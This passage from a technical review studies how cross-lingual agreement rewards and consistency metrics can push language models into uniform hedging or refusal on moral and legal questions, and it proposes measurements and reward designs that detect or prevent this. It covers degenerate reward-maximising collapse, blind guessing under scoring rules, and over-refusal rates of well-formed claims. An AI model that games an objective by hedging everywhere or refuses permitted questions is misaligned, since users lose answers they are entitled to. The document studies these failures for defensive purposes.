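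The researchers also tested several models they had not trained. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the safest, giving harmful responses to fewer than 2% of the prompts. It nearly always answered with the same short apology and refusal in English, whatever the language of the prompt. For a harmful request, this response is consistent and safe, but it doesn't help someone who can't read English.

### No direct test on moral or legal questions

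None of these six studies trains a model to agree across languages on open moral or legal questions and then reports how often it hedges or refuses. Elhady and colleagues' experiment comes closest in method, because their reward pools the model's own answers from all languages. Adapting it would only require replacing the mathematics problems with questions like the one about Daniel, and the program that extracts numbers with a judge that sorts replies into verdicts, conditional answers, empty hedges and refusals.

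## Why agreement scores miss the collapse, and which measurements show it

Anyone who ran that experiment would probably judge it by how often the model's answers matched across languages, and a model that had learned to hedge about everything would score very well. Like the agreement rewards, the common agreement scores are calculated one question at a time, so they don't measure whether different questions get different answers. Most of the numbers below are for invented models, because researchers have mainly applied these scores to facts and exam questions.

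### Raw agreement and the most common answer

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer in two languages. A model that gives the same hedge to every question scores 100%, and so does a model that always refuses, if the evaluator counts refusals as answers.

Another common score is the percentage of sampled answers to one question that match the most frequent answer. In the original example about Daniel, "permissible" and "wrong" each made up half of the forty answers, so the score is 50%. A uniform hedge or refusal again scores 100%. If an evaluator calculates the score within each language and averages the results, the original model gets 80%, which hides the split between the languages.

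If a test offers only verdicts as answers, the evaluator has to record a hedging model as choosing one of them. A model with no preference may fall back on a habit such as picking option A, and if the translations keep the options in the same order, its answers will match across languages every time. Aya did something similar when it chose the same letter for nearly every exam question. An evaluator can catch this habit by shuffling the options separately in each language. On two-option questions, the answers of a model that always picks A would then match only about half the time. Shuffling would not catch a model that picks "permissible" wherever it appears.

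The similarity scores that Qi and colleagues used for open answers have the same weakness, because faithful translations of the same hedge would score close to the maximum.

### What RankC leaves out

*Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) introduced RankC to measure consistency independently of accuracy. An earlier measure counted only the correct answers that two languages shared, so it ignored cases where a model gave the same wrong answer in both.

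RankC starts with a list of $N$ candidate answers, which the model ranks by probability in each language. For every $j$ from 1 to $N$, the evaluator calculates $P_j$, the share of the top $j$ candidates that the two rankings have in common. The score for the question is a weighted average:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j P_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

The weights fall quickly, so the top of the ranking matters most. In the paper's example, a model ranks possible original languages of *The Godfather*. Asked in English, it ranks Italian first, then English, then Russian. Asked in Spanish, it ranks Italian first, then Russian, then English. The two rankings share their top answer, one of their top two, and all of their top three. Weighting these overlaps by 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 gives a score of 0.88, even though the model's top answer is wrong in both languages.

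A model could score just as well by hedging. Suppose an evaluator offers "permissible", "wrong" and "it depends" as the answers about Daniel, and the model ranks "it depends" first in both languages. The model scores at least 0.88, and it scores 1 if it also ranks "permissible" and "wrong" in the same order in both languages.

If "it depends" is not on the list of options, the score doesn't measure hedging. Suppose a model hedges 98% of the time in conversation, and in English it says "permissible" 1.2% of the time and "wrong" 0.8% of the time. RankC is 1 if the Hindi shares are the same, but 0.27, the lowest possible score with two options, if they are reversed. Two users would be very unlikely to notice the difference, since both would nearly always get a hedge.

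Liu and colleagues used RankC partly because it depends only on the order of the listed candidates, whereas comparing full response distributions would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible text. Ignoring the size of the probabilities was also reasonable. Gemma3-12B gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is" but only 0.13 after the German equivalent, and it would be odd to call this a disagreement about France. On a moral question, though, the missing probability might belong to hedges and refusals, which RankC would not register.

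RankC scores are also hard to compare between tests because the average score for random rankings depends on the number of candidates. It is about 0.16 with ten candidates and about 0.38 with four. Qi and colleagues (2023) treat roughly 0.63 as highly consistent because a shared top answer contributes that much by itself when there are ten candidates. With four, a shared top answer guarantees a score of at least 0.85. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B's score of 0.66 on the four-option MMMLU exam therefore shows much less agreement than the 0.63 threshold would suggest.

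*Spearman's rank correlation* avoids this problem, because random rankings average 0. The rankings for *The Godfather* would score only 0.5. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) uses this measure to compare rankings between languages, and notes that a consistent model can make many incorrect predictions. But a model that ranks the options in the same order for every question still scores 1, because the measure again compares two rankings for a single question.

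### Correcting for agreement by chance

Cohen's kappa does look across questions. It compares how often two languages agree with how often they would agree if their answers were unrelated:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how often each answer occurs in each language. Kappa is 1 when the answers agree perfectly across languages and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

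Suppose a model hedges on 95% of questions in English and 95% in Hindi, says "permissible" on the rest, and the exceptions in one language are independent of those in the other. It hedges in both languages on 90.25% of questions and says "permissible" in both on 0.25%, so raw agreement is 90.5%. Agreement expected by chance is also 90.5%, so kappa is 0, and knowing the English answer to a question doesn't help an evaluator predict the Hindi one.

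If the model hedges on every question, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 1, so kappa is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined. This should alert the evaluator, but readers can easily miss the problem if kappa is reported as 1.0 instead. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) had two sessions of AI models rate the same responses. Both sessions rated all 40 responses from one trained model as correct, and Yin reports a kappa of 1.0. Under this convention, a fully collapsed model would also get a perfect score.

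A well-known objection to kappa is that it can be low simply because one answer really is common. For example, suppose the landlord is in the wrong in 95 of 100 legal questions. The English and Hindi answers are both "wrong" on 93 questions, both "permissible" on 3, and different on 4, two in each direction. They agree on 96% of questions, but kappa is only 0.58. If each verdict had made up half the answers, the same 96% would have given a kappa of 0.92. Yin's ratings show the same effect. The two sessions agreed on 22 of 24 items in one set, but kappa was 0.70, which implies about 72% agreement by chance.

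A low kappa can therefore mean either that the model has nearly collapsed or that the test contains mostly one kind of case. An evaluator can rule out the second explanation by choosing questions that call for different answers in roughly equal numbers, and can report the share of each answer next to kappa so that readers can check.

A high kappa doesn't show that the answers are sensible. A model could score 1 by calling every act "wrong" when the question is long and "permissible" when it is short. Training can produce arbitrary rules of this kind, as it did in Ding's experiment, where the small network settled on a balanced pattern unrelated to the sums.

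### How refusals change the score

Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions in English and Arabic. The model refuses 30 in both languages and another 30 only in Arabic. It gives verdicts in both languages on the remaining 40, and 36 of those match. Its agreement score depends almost entirely on how the evaluator treats the refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | This model's agreement | Agreement of a model that always refuses |
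|---|---|---|
| Drop any question with a refusal | 36 of 40, or 90% | No result |
| Treat refusal as one more possible answer | 66 of 100, or 66% | 100% |
| Count a refusal as matching anything | 96 of 100, or 96% | 100% |

Dropping refusals is reasonable when the aim is to compare verdicts, as it was for Li and colleagues. But the 90% score covers only the 40 questions that the model answered in both languages, which may well be the easier ones. If a developer used this score as a training target, the model could raise it by refusing wherever its answers in the two languages disagreed. A reward that penalizes only contradictions would encourage the same behavior, because it counts refusals as matches.

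Reporting the refusals separately is more informative. In this example, the evaluator would state that the model refused 30% of questions in both languages and another 30% in only one, and that its verdicts matched on 90% of the questions it answered in both.

Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, offer a compromise for evaluators who want a single number. They asked ten models opinion questions in English, five times each, on 20 topics such as surrogacy and free speech. The answers ranged from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "neutral" in the middle, or the models could refuse. The researchers placed the ordinary answers on a line at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and refusal off the line at $0.5i$, where $i$ is the imaginary unit. They called the result a "complex Likert scale", after the usual agree-disagree scale in surveys.

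On this scale, refusal is equally far from agreement and disagreement. It is 0.5 from a neutral answer, about 0.71 from a mild opinion and about 1.12 from a strong one. The reliability score is 1 minus half the average distance between repeated answers. The score is therefore 0 for two opposite strong opinions, 0.44 for a strong opinion paired with a refusal, and 0.75 for a neutral answer paired with a refusal.

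An evaluator could apply the same formula to answers in different languages. The score would separate a refusal from a neutral answer, which is useful if the model hedges about Daniel in English and refuses in Arabic. But a model that always refused would still get a perfect score, because identical answers are at distance 0 wherever they are on the scale.

Kour and colleagues' other two measures also favor collapse. The non-neutrality index averages the strength of a model's opinions, counting refusals as 0. Topical consistency is 1 minus the standard deviation of a model's average answers within a topic. The researchers want models for business use to have a low non-neutrality index and high topical consistency. A model that answered "neutral" to everything would get the best possible score on both, and on reliability too.

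They also report a strong negative correlation between the two measures and interpret it as a tension between having strong opinions and being consistent. Part of that correlation must be arithmetic, since answers that are all close to 0 can't vary much. The researchers acknowledge that inconsistency within a topic may reflect a nuanced view that their measure can't capture, and that neutrality isn't always desirable.

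### Measurements that reveal collapse

Coverage is the share of questions on which a model gives a verdict or a conditional answer. A model that gives an empty hedge to every question has a coverage of 0. Conditional answers count so that a model isn't penalized for explaining when Daniel was wrong and when he wasn't, but someone has to check that the conditions are real, for instance by supplying the missing fact and asking again. Coverage can't be used to detect a model that always says "wrong", because that model's coverage is 100%.

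To find that model, an evaluator can look at how the answers are spread over questions. The simplest measure is the share of all questions that receive the model's most common answer. On a balanced test, a share near 100% indicates collapse, whether the answer is a verdict, a hedge or a refusal. A model that tossed a coin for each verdict would pass this check, so it needs a measure of agreement beside it. (Mutual information combines the two in one number.)

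Agreement among committed answers covers only the questions on which the model takes a side or gives a conditional answer in both languages, so matching hedges cannot raise the score. The score can still rise because the model has stopped answering difficult questions, so the evaluator should report how many questions the score covers.

Paired questions are the most direct test of whether a model's answers depend on the facts. Each pair describes two similar acts that call for different verdicts. In one version of Daniel's story, the stranger is freezing and has no phone. In the other, there is no stranger, and Daniel misses the move because he would rather watch television. The model passes if it answers "permissible" to the first and "wrong" to the second. A model that gives the same answer to both fails, and one that chooses between the two verdicts at random passes a quarter of the time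 in each language.

Legal pairs can change only the jurisdiction. For the late deposit, the verdict should change with the state in every language. An evaluator can write many such pairs from statutes and translate them.

Moral pairs require a small answer key, although agreement training was supposed to remove the need for one. If the key covers only clear-cut cases, the evaluator also needs contested questions with the missing facts supplied, because a model may start hedging or refusing on those first.

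The following table compares three invented models on 100 questions in English and Hindi. The questions form 50 pairs, each with one wrong act and one permissible act, and all the hedges are empty.

| Measurement (invented numbers) | Discriminating model | Always "wrong" | Always "it depends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | Undefined | Undefined |
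| Coverage in each language | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Share of questions given the most common answer | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement among committed answers | 91% | 100% | No data |
| Pairs judged correctly in both languages | 68% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who looked only at raw agreement would choose either of the collapsed models over the useful one. A developer who looked at both coverage and agreement among committed answers would still choose the model that always says "wrong". The paired questions distinguish the useful model from both collapsed models.

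Where an answer key exists, an evaluator should also divide matching answers into correct and incorrect ones, as von Rad and colleagues did with facts. Otherwise a model that got every pair backwards in both languages would look good on every row of the table except the last.

Some questions should have different answers in different languages, and these can reveal too much agreement. Qi and colleagues' 2026 test had only 60 such questions for English and Persian. Before consistency training, Qwen2.5 answered about 22% correctly in English and 16% in Persian, which left little room for accuracy to fall. Its stable accuracy after training is therefore weaker evidence against excessive agreement than it first appears.

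### Testing refusals on sound claims as well as flawed ones

A test containing only questions that call for refusal can't distinguish good judgment from a habit of refusing. Yin's study addresses this problem in a single-setting experiment on evidence. It doesn't compare languages or include moral questions. It is a "knock-in" study, a term borrowed from genetics for adding one component to an otherwise unchanged system. Here the system was Qwen2.5-14B, and the added component was training in when to refuse.

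The prompts told the model to act on an analysis with a statistical flaw, such as ignoring the people who didn't answer a survey. The correct response was to treat the conclusion as unsupported. The original model did so in 10 of 40 rated responses, and the trained model did so in all 40. A model that rejected everything might have produced the same result, so Yin also tested 281 well-formed claims. The trained model wrongly refused 1.1% of them, compared with 8.9% for the original model and 91.1% for another version that Yin trained.

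Both versions first trained on written answers to 1,063 prompts and then went through 60 steps of GRPO, with a language model as the judge. In the first stage, one version trained on each prompt with its proper answer. For the other, Yin shuffled the answers, so most prompts came with the answer to a different prompt. This version trained on the same set of answers but could not learn which claims deserved a refusal. The rewards in the second stage matched the prompts correctly for both versions, but this brief training did not undo the effect of the shuffling.

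The version with shuffled answers was also bad at rejecting flawed claims. The AI raters judged only 5% of its responses to these claims correct, although an automatic judge had scored it at 56.2%. Yin concludes that automatic judges are unreliable on this material. The false-refusal rates of 1.1% and 91.1% also come from automatic judging, so the exact figures are uncertain. When the AI raters rechecked 18 of the properly trained model's responses to well-formed claims, one session found no false refusals and the other found one.

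The study has other weaknesses. The 40 rated responses per model came from only eight templates, and 276 of the 281 well-formed claims were the same kind as the training data. Yin did not document a check for overlap between the training and test items, or record which AI models rated the responses. The results provide little evidence about reward training, because the model already rejected every flawed claim after the first stage.

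The design would still suit cross-lingual tests. In each language, an evaluator could ask some questions that lack a decisive fact and some that include it, and report how often the model hedges or refuses on each kind. Studies of multilingual safety training mainly count safe responses to harmful prompts, which are the equivalent of Yin's flawed claims. For questions like Daniel's, the scoring would need to count a conditional answer as declaring that information is missing, which Yin's rules don't do.

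## Pairing agreement with correct answers or with a reference model

A model that gives the same empty hedge in every language earns the maximum agreement reward, so a developer using that reward needs a second objective that gives the hedge a lower score. Pres and colleagues recommend adding an objective that scores each answer separately, "to prevent trivial solutions". It can reward correct answers or be a reference penalty, which keeps the model's answer probabilities close to those of a fixed earlier model. Both options are hard to apply to Daniel's case, because no answer key includes him and the earlier model may already hedge about him. The figures about him below again come from applying formulas to invented shares and don't appear in the papers.

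### Three ways to combine the objectives

With a hard constraint, the developer considers only perfectly consistent models and picks the one that does best on the per-question objective. A model that always hedges and a model that always gives the correct verdict both meet the constraint, but the second would score higher against an answer key.

Ordinary training can't easily enforce such a constraint, so Pres and colleagues suggest enforcing it while the model is in use, by sampling answers and discarding inconsistent ones. This removes verdicts more often than hedges. In the earlier example about Daniel, 50% of the model's answers in English and Spanish are "permissible", 10% are "wrong" and 40% are hedges. In Arabic and Hindi, the percentages for the two verdicts are swapped. If a program draws one answer in each language and keeps the set only when all four match, it keeps about 3% of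 sets, and 84% of those consist entirely of hedges. If it discards only sets that contain both verdicts, it keeps 38% of sets, and 60% of the answers in them are hedges.

A weighted sum is easier to train. The model maximizes the per-question score plus the consistency score multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. In the example of the landlord who keeps a deposit for no reason, suppose the answer key gives 1 for "wrong" and 0 for a hedge. If each answer also gets $\lambda$ times its share of the pooled answers, a hedge can score higher than the correct verdict only when its share exceeds the verdict's by more than $1/\lambda$, which can't happen when $\lambda$ is 1 or less.

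The log-share reward offers no such protection, because it has no lower limit. With $\lambda$ at 1, a hedge earns more than the correct verdict once the model hedges about 2.7 times as often as it gives that verdict. If the model hedges about the landlord 60% of the time and gives the correct verdict, "wrong", 20% of the time, a hedge earns −0.51 and the correct verdict earns −0.61. On the question about Daniel, the key contributes nothing under either formula, so the agreement reward alone determines the outcome, however small $\lambda$ is.

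The remaining form is a projection, in which the developer finds the consistent answer distribution closest to the model's current one and moves the model towards it. According to Pres and colleagues, researchers usually do a single round, in which they sample answers, keep the consistent ones and fine-tune the model on those. If the filter required all four languages to match, 84% of the training answers about Daniel would be hedges. A model that learned these proportions exactly would hedge more than 99.9% of the time after a second round. The per-question objective therefore has to counteract a training set that the filter has biased towards hedging.

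### A reward for correct answers in twelve languages

Von Rad and colleagues used a reward that makes refusing everywhere the worst possible strategy. Their training questions about facts each have four options and exist in 12 languages. The model answers once in every language, and the set of answers earns

$$R = \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} r_\ell + b$$

where $r_\ell$ is 1 for the correct option, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 for an answer that matches none of the options. The bonus $b$ is 1 if all twelve answers are correct and 0 otherwise.

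| Answers in the 12 languages | Reward |
|---|---|
| All correct | 13 |
| Eleven correct, one wrong option | 11 |
| Eleven correct, one refusal | 10.5 |
| The same random guess in every language | 3.25 on average |
| A separate random guess in each language | 3.00 on average |
| The same wrong option in every language | 0 |
| A refusal in every language | −6 |

Agreement earns nothing by itself here. Twelve matching mistakes earn 0, exactly like twelve different ones, and only correct answers can earn the bonus.

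The drawback is that a model that doesn't know the answer should always guess. A blind guess among four options earns 0.25 on average in each language, while "I don't know" loses half a point. The researchers describe answers outside the list as hallucinations, but the same penalty applies to an honest admission of ignorance. The bonus also makes guessing the same option in every language slightly better than guessing separately in each, though a quarter of a point is a weak incentive.

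Like an agreement reward, this reward can't fix a model that has already collapsed, because all eight sets of answers that GRPO compares for each fact would score −6, leaving no difference in reward to learn from. Some disagreements between languages could persist for the same reason. A model might always be right in eleven languages and always wrong in Swahili. If each answer receives its set's total, as the formula suggests, all eight sets would score 11 and the Swahili mistake would remain.

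This reward would also penalize good answers if it were applied to Daniel's case with the options "permissible" and "wrong". An answer that explains when he was wrong and when he wasn't matches neither option, so it would earn less than an incorrect verdict. The developer could add "it depends" as an option, but would then have to decide which questions it is correct for.

### Making abstention better than a bad guess

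Swapping the scores for abstaining and for a wrong option would remove the incentive to guess blindly. If abstaining scored 0 and a wrong option scored −0.5, a blind guess among four options would average −0.125, which is worse than abstaining. Ignoring the bonus, answering would score higher than abstaining on average only when the model's chance of being right exceeded one third.

A developer can set this threshold at any level and state it in the prompt. Let $t$ be the confidence required to answer. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs $t/(1-t)$. A model with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

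$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

if it answers, which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 50%, an error costs 1 point. At 75%, it costs 3.

In the earlier example of the late deposit, with tenants evenly divided between two states, "yes" is right half the time. At a 75% threshold, it scores −1 on average, so abstaining is better. Explaining how the answer depends on the state would be better still, but if the scoring program treats a conditional answer as an abstention, the model gets no more credit for it than for "I don't know".

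Setting the threshold too high can cause the collapse the developer wants to avoid. At 95%, an error loses 19 points, so a model that is right 90% of the time on every question would average −1 point per answer and do best by never answering. A separate agreement reward would make this worse, since abstentions match across languages more easily than verdicts often do. Giving the agreement bonus only for correct answers, as von Rad and colleagues do, avoids rewarding matching abstentions.

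In Daniel's case, $p$ is hard to interpret. A model can be 75% confident about how a court will rule or what a statute says, but without an answer key, nobody can check whether it is right about Daniel three quarters of the time.

### Penalizing mistakes that match

Another approach is to penalize wrong answers for resembling one another. Qi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used it to train models that search documents in several languages before answering a factual question. Each GRPO group contains answers to the same question asked in different languages.

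A program first scores each answer by the fraction of the correct answer's three-character sequences that it contains. Answers below a cutoff count as wrong. For each wrong answer, the program finds the most similar other wrong answer in the group and calculates

$$\text{penalty} = \max(0,\ m - 0.5)\times\min\left(1,\ \frac{n}{5}\right)$$

where $m$ is the similarity of the two answers, from 0 to 1, and $n$ is the number of wrong answers. Five identical mistakes therefore each receive a penalty of 0.5. The program multiplies this by a constant and subtracts it from the answer's score, but never lets the result fall below 0.

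The penalty seems to have helped. When the researchers removed it, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on one multilingual test fell from 41.2% to 30.8%. A competing method's reward also collapsed at around step 160, while the full method's kept rising, but the two methods differ in more than the penalty.

The penalty would do much less against a uniform refusal. A refusal usually contains almost none of the correct answer, so its score is already close to 0 and there is almost nothing to subtract. Eight identical refusals and eight unrelated mistakes would all score about 0. The penalty matters only for wrong answers close enough to the correct one to earn partial credit.

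The way the program compares text creates two further gaps. An English refusal and its Arabic translation share no characters, so the program wouldn't count them as the same answer. And a hedge that mentions every verdict would always earn full marks, because it would contain the correct answer. If that answer were "permissible", for example, the reply "it could be permissible or wrong" would be marked correct.

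A judge that compared meanings could close both gaps, and the developer could allow negative rewards, but the penalty would still apply only where someone had decided which answers were wrong.

### What a reference model can prevent

The method that Liu and colleagues developed, DCO, needs no answer key because it relies on an earlier version of the model. Take a question in English, with Hindi as the other language. Let $\rho$ be the earlier model's distribution over English answers. Let $\tilde\rho$ be the distribution that results from translating the question into Hindi, letting the earlier model answer there, and translating its answers back. The new model $\pi$ should minimize

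$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \tilde\rho(y)\right]$$

The first term is the reference penalty, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from $\rho$. The second rewards answers that the earlier model would also give in Hindi, with a strength of $\beta$. Combining the logarithms turns the whole expression into the distance between $\pi$ and a single target distribution, plus a constant. The minimum is therefore the target itself:

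$$\pi^*(y) \propto \rho(y)\,\tilde\rho(y)^{\beta}$$

DCO trains the model's raw scores for each answer to match the logarithm of this product, so the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training.

Multiplying the two distributions gives more weight to the language in which the model is confident, so DCO can raise accuracy. On exam questions, the theoretical optimum for Qwen2.5-14B was 77.0% accurate, compared with 72.5% for the untrained model in English, its best language.

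The same multiplication increases hedging about Daniel. Suppose the earlier model answers "permissible", "wrong" and "it depends" in the proportions 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 in English, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 in Hindi. With $\beta$ at 1, the products are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.16, or 0.19, 0.19 and 0.62 after rescaling to add up to 1. Hedging rises from 40% to 62% in both languages, even though the training penalizes moving away from the earlier model.

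With Spanish and Arabic added at equal weight, hedging reaches 84%. The filter that kept answers only when all four matched gave the same figure, because the chance that four independent answers match is also a product of their probabilities.

DCO can favor a hedge even where a pooled reward would favor the verdicts. Suppose that in English a model answers "permissible" 65% of the time, "wrong" 5% and hedges 30%, with the two verdict rates swapped in Hindi. The pool contains 35% of each verdict and 30% hedges, so a pooled reward would make hedges rarer. Under DCO, hedging rises to 58%, because each verdict is common in one language but rare in the other, which makes the product of its two probabilities smaller than the hedge's. The more sharply the verdicts differ between the two languages, the more DCO favors an answer that is moderately common in both.

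The choice of $\beta$ changes this result a great deal. Liu and colleagues tested settings of 0.1 in one language and 10 in the other, which keep the first language close to its original answers. Applied to the 40% example, their formula gives:

| Setting | English: permissible / wrong / hedge | Hindi: permissible / wrong / hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% / 10% / 40% | 10% / 50% / 40% |
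| Equal strengths | 19% / 19% / 62% | 19% / 19% / 62% |
| English kept nearly fixed | 46% / 11% / 43% | 70% / 0% / 30% |
| Hindi kept nearly fixed | 0% / 70% / 30% | 11% / 46% / 43% |

Keeping the English answers nearly fixed reduces hedging in Hindi because "permissible" is the most common English answer. If the model instead hedged in 50% of its English answers and answered "permissible" in 40%, the same setting would turn 97% of the Hindi answers into hedges. Developers should therefore check how often the model hedges in a language before using it as the anchor.

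The reference limits the damage because both distributions in the formula come from the earlier model and don't change during training. Hedging therefore stops at 62% instead of continuing to reinforce itself. A refusal that makes up 1% of answers in both languages becomes rarer, whereas a reward that only penalizes contradictions could make it dominant. These limits hold for one round of training. If the developer used the trained model as the reference for a second round, hedging would rise to 84%, and then to 98% in a third.

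A reference penalty protects less against hedging when the agreement reward changes with the model's answers, as the pooled log-share reward does. Under the idealized update from He and colleagues' analysis, with the verdicts evenly split, hedging that starts at 40% settles at 47% if the penalty strength is 2 and at 68% if it is 1.25. At a strength of 1 or less, hedging spreads to every answer. Elhady and colleagues used a strength of 0.001. GRPO rescales rewards, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but a penalty that small would probably do little to stop hedging from spreading.

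The DCO experiments didn't measure hedging, so they couldn't reveal any of this. If a developer gave DCO only "permissible" and "wrong" as candidates for Daniel, training wouldn't directly compare either verdict with a hedge. It would push both languages towards an even split between the two verdicts, which is consistent but no more helpful.

### Where correct answers could come from

For factual questions, von Rad and colleagues could take the answers from Wikidata, a public database, but they still kept only 58,807 of 100,113 candidate questions after checking for errors, leaked answers and other defects. For moral and legal questions, a developer has several possible sources of answers, but each covers only some of the questions.

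Court decisions can supply answers to legal questions. The developer names the jurisdiction and the date, translates the facts of the case, and compares the model's verdict with the court's. But a judgment is one court's decision, and a higher court may overturn it. Parties also tend to settle when the outcome is obvious, so cases that reach a judgment may be harder than ordinary ones. Training a model to give the winning side's answer with certainty could teach it to be overconfident about close cases. Questions taken from statutes, such as the one about the late deposit, have clearer answers but mainly test whether the model knows the rule.

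For moral questions, the developer could build the answer key from cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as the landlord who keeps a deposit for no reason. Someone would still have to confirm that people agree in every society where the model will be used, not just among annotators in one country. The key would also exclude Daniel's case and most of the other questions for which a developer wanted agreement training.

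Survey data could cover contested cases. Suppose 55% of people say Daniel's act was permissible and 45% say it was wrong. Giving the model one point for matching a randomly chosen respondent wouldn't teach it to reproduce this split, because always answering "permissible" earns 0.55 points on average, while answering in the proportions 55 to 45 earns only 0.505. The developer would need a proper scoring rule, under which stating the true probabilities earns the most on average. Pres and colleagues propose one for a related purpose, training models to state how likely they are to answer correctly.

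A model could match the survey perfectly by telling 55% of users that Daniel did nothing wrong and 45% that he did, but this would be of limited use and would conflict with the agreement rewards that push models towards certainty. The model could instead report the split: "Slightly more than half of people surveyed thought he was right to stay." This answer is specific, checkable and the same in every language, but it describes public opinion without answering the user's question of whether Daniel was wrong.

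Surveys in different languages may also give different results, in which case a separate answer key for each language would conflict with the agreement reward. Liu and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate cultural differences.

One way around this is to tie the answer to values that the user has declared, regardless of language. Pres and colleagues describe a consistency rule under which two users with the same declared values should get matching answers that respect those values. When two sets of values call for different behavior, each answer should follow its own user's values and not the other user's. A uniform hedge breaks this rule because the same answer can't follow only the first user's values and also only the second's. They add that the values should come from the user and that developers shouldn't infer them from protected characteristics.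 The rule requires someone to write each set of values precisely enough for a judge to tell whether an answer follows it.

### Why clear cases may not protect contested ones

Suppose a developer rewards a model for correct verdicts on clear cases and for agreement across languages on all cases. A model that calls the landlord's conduct wrong and says "it depends" about Daniel, in every language, gets the full reward for both. This could be sensible if the model explained what Daniel's case depends on, but it would get the same reward for an empty hedge or a refusal.

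The model could learn to separate the two kinds of question quite easily, because Daniel's story contains a reason on each side and the landlord's doesn't. If the answer key contains only one-sided stories, the model can hedge about two-sided ones without penalty.

The clear cases also stop influencing training once the model has learned them, because GRPO learns from differences in reward and the sampled answers then all earn the same reward. The answer key has an effect again only if hedges reappear on those cases. It could therefore usefully stop hedging from spreading to the clear cases, but it would leave the contested questions to the agreement reward.

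In Ding's theory, a leaning shared by all questions can carry hedging from contested questions to clear ones. While the model is still learning the clear cases, the same leaning could presumably carry verdicts from clear questions to contested ones. This wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, because a model that is generally readier to take sides would be less likely to hedge about Daniel, but also less likely to give the conditional answer his case deserves.

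Results from factual training suggest some caution about how far such effects reach. After GRPO training, OLMo 2's accuracy at recalling facts without answer options rose by 8.4 points in the training languages and 5.9 points in other languages, but its accuracy on harder exam questions barely changed. In that experiment, the benefits carried over to new languages much better than to a new kind of question, and going from a dishonest landlord to a broken promise is also a change in the kind of question.

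A developer could narrow the gap by training on contested stories with the decisive facts supplied. For example, the answer key could give a verdict for the version in which the stranger is freezing and has no phone. The original question leaves those facts out, so its correct answer still could not be a verdict. For that question, the key would have to accept a conditional answer and reject an empty hedge, and the judge would have to tell them apart in all four languages.

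## Rewarding answers that differ when the questions differ

A developer with no answer key for contested questions can still penalize collapse, because a collapsed model gives similar answers to different questions. An informativeness term is a part of the reward that an answer earns only if it varies with the question or commits to something. The most developed designs come from economics, where researchers created them for people who grade essays or label images. None of the work below tests such a term on moral or legal questions in several languages, so the figures about Daniel are again invented.

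### Paying people whose answers nobody can check

Peer prediction schemes pay people for reports that nobody can verify, based on how those reports compare with other people's. The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays two students whenever they give an essay the same grade. Both can then earn the maximum by giving every essay an A without reading it. This is an uninformative equilibrium, meaning that the grades don't depend on the essays and neither student can earn more by changing strategy alone. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, call such equilibria the long-standing Achilles heel of peer prediction. Every scheme has at least one, so designers try to make them pay less than honest work.

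An agreement reward is a form of output agreement in which languages take the place of student graders. The students would have to coordinate to all give As, but a single model writes the answers in every language and can adopt the same habit in each.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a remedy for tasks with two possible answers. They reward two people for agreeing on the same task, then subtract the agreement expected from their answers to different tasks. Suppose a model answers questions in English and Hindi, half about wrong acts and half about permissible ones. Its verdicts in the two languages match 80% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different questions, so it scores 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.3. A model that gives the same hedge to everything scores 1 − 1, or 0, and so does one that tosses a coin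 for each verdict (0.5 − 0.5).

Averaged over many questions, this score is the numerator of Cohen's kappa, and it shares kappa's problem with unbalanced tests. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that the reward for honest work approaches zero when nearly all tasks have the same correct answer. A perfect model scores 0.5 on the balanced test, but would score 0.095 if 95 of the 100 acts were wrong.

GRPO cancels any amount subtracted equally from a whole group's scores, including the subtraction in the original scheme. There, the amount subtracted for Daniel's question depends only on answers to other questions, so it is the same for all ten Hindi answers about him. The developer can instead base the amount subtracted from each answer's score on how common that answer is among the answers to other questions, which leaves the average score unchanged.

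In the pool with 30% "permissible", 30% "wrong" and 40% hedges, the rewards depend on how the model answers other questions. If it hedges on 50% of them and gives each verdict 25% of the time, a hedge about Daniel earns 0.40 − 0.50, or −0.10, and a verdict earns 0.30 − 0.25, or +0.05, so training now favors the verdicts. If it hedges on only 20% of them and gives each verdict 40% of the time, the hedge earns +0.20 and a verdict earns −0.10, so training favors the hedge.

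This reward favors hedging on questions where the model hedges more than usual. That may be reasonable for a contested question, but the hedge can still be uninformative. The reward term must also be included from the start of training, because it can't reverse a complete collapse under GRPO.

### What changes with a third answer

Open moral questions have at least three kinds of answer, since "it depends" is one of them. Shnayder and colleagues show that the simple rule can then reward people for merging two answers that tend to occur together. Suppose a model's English and Hindi answers to the same questions are distributed like this:

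| | Hindi "permissible" | Hindi hedge | Hindi "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| English "permissible" | 15% | 10% | 2.5% |
| English hedge | 10% | 15% | 2.5% |
| English "wrong" | 2.5% | 2.5% | 40% |

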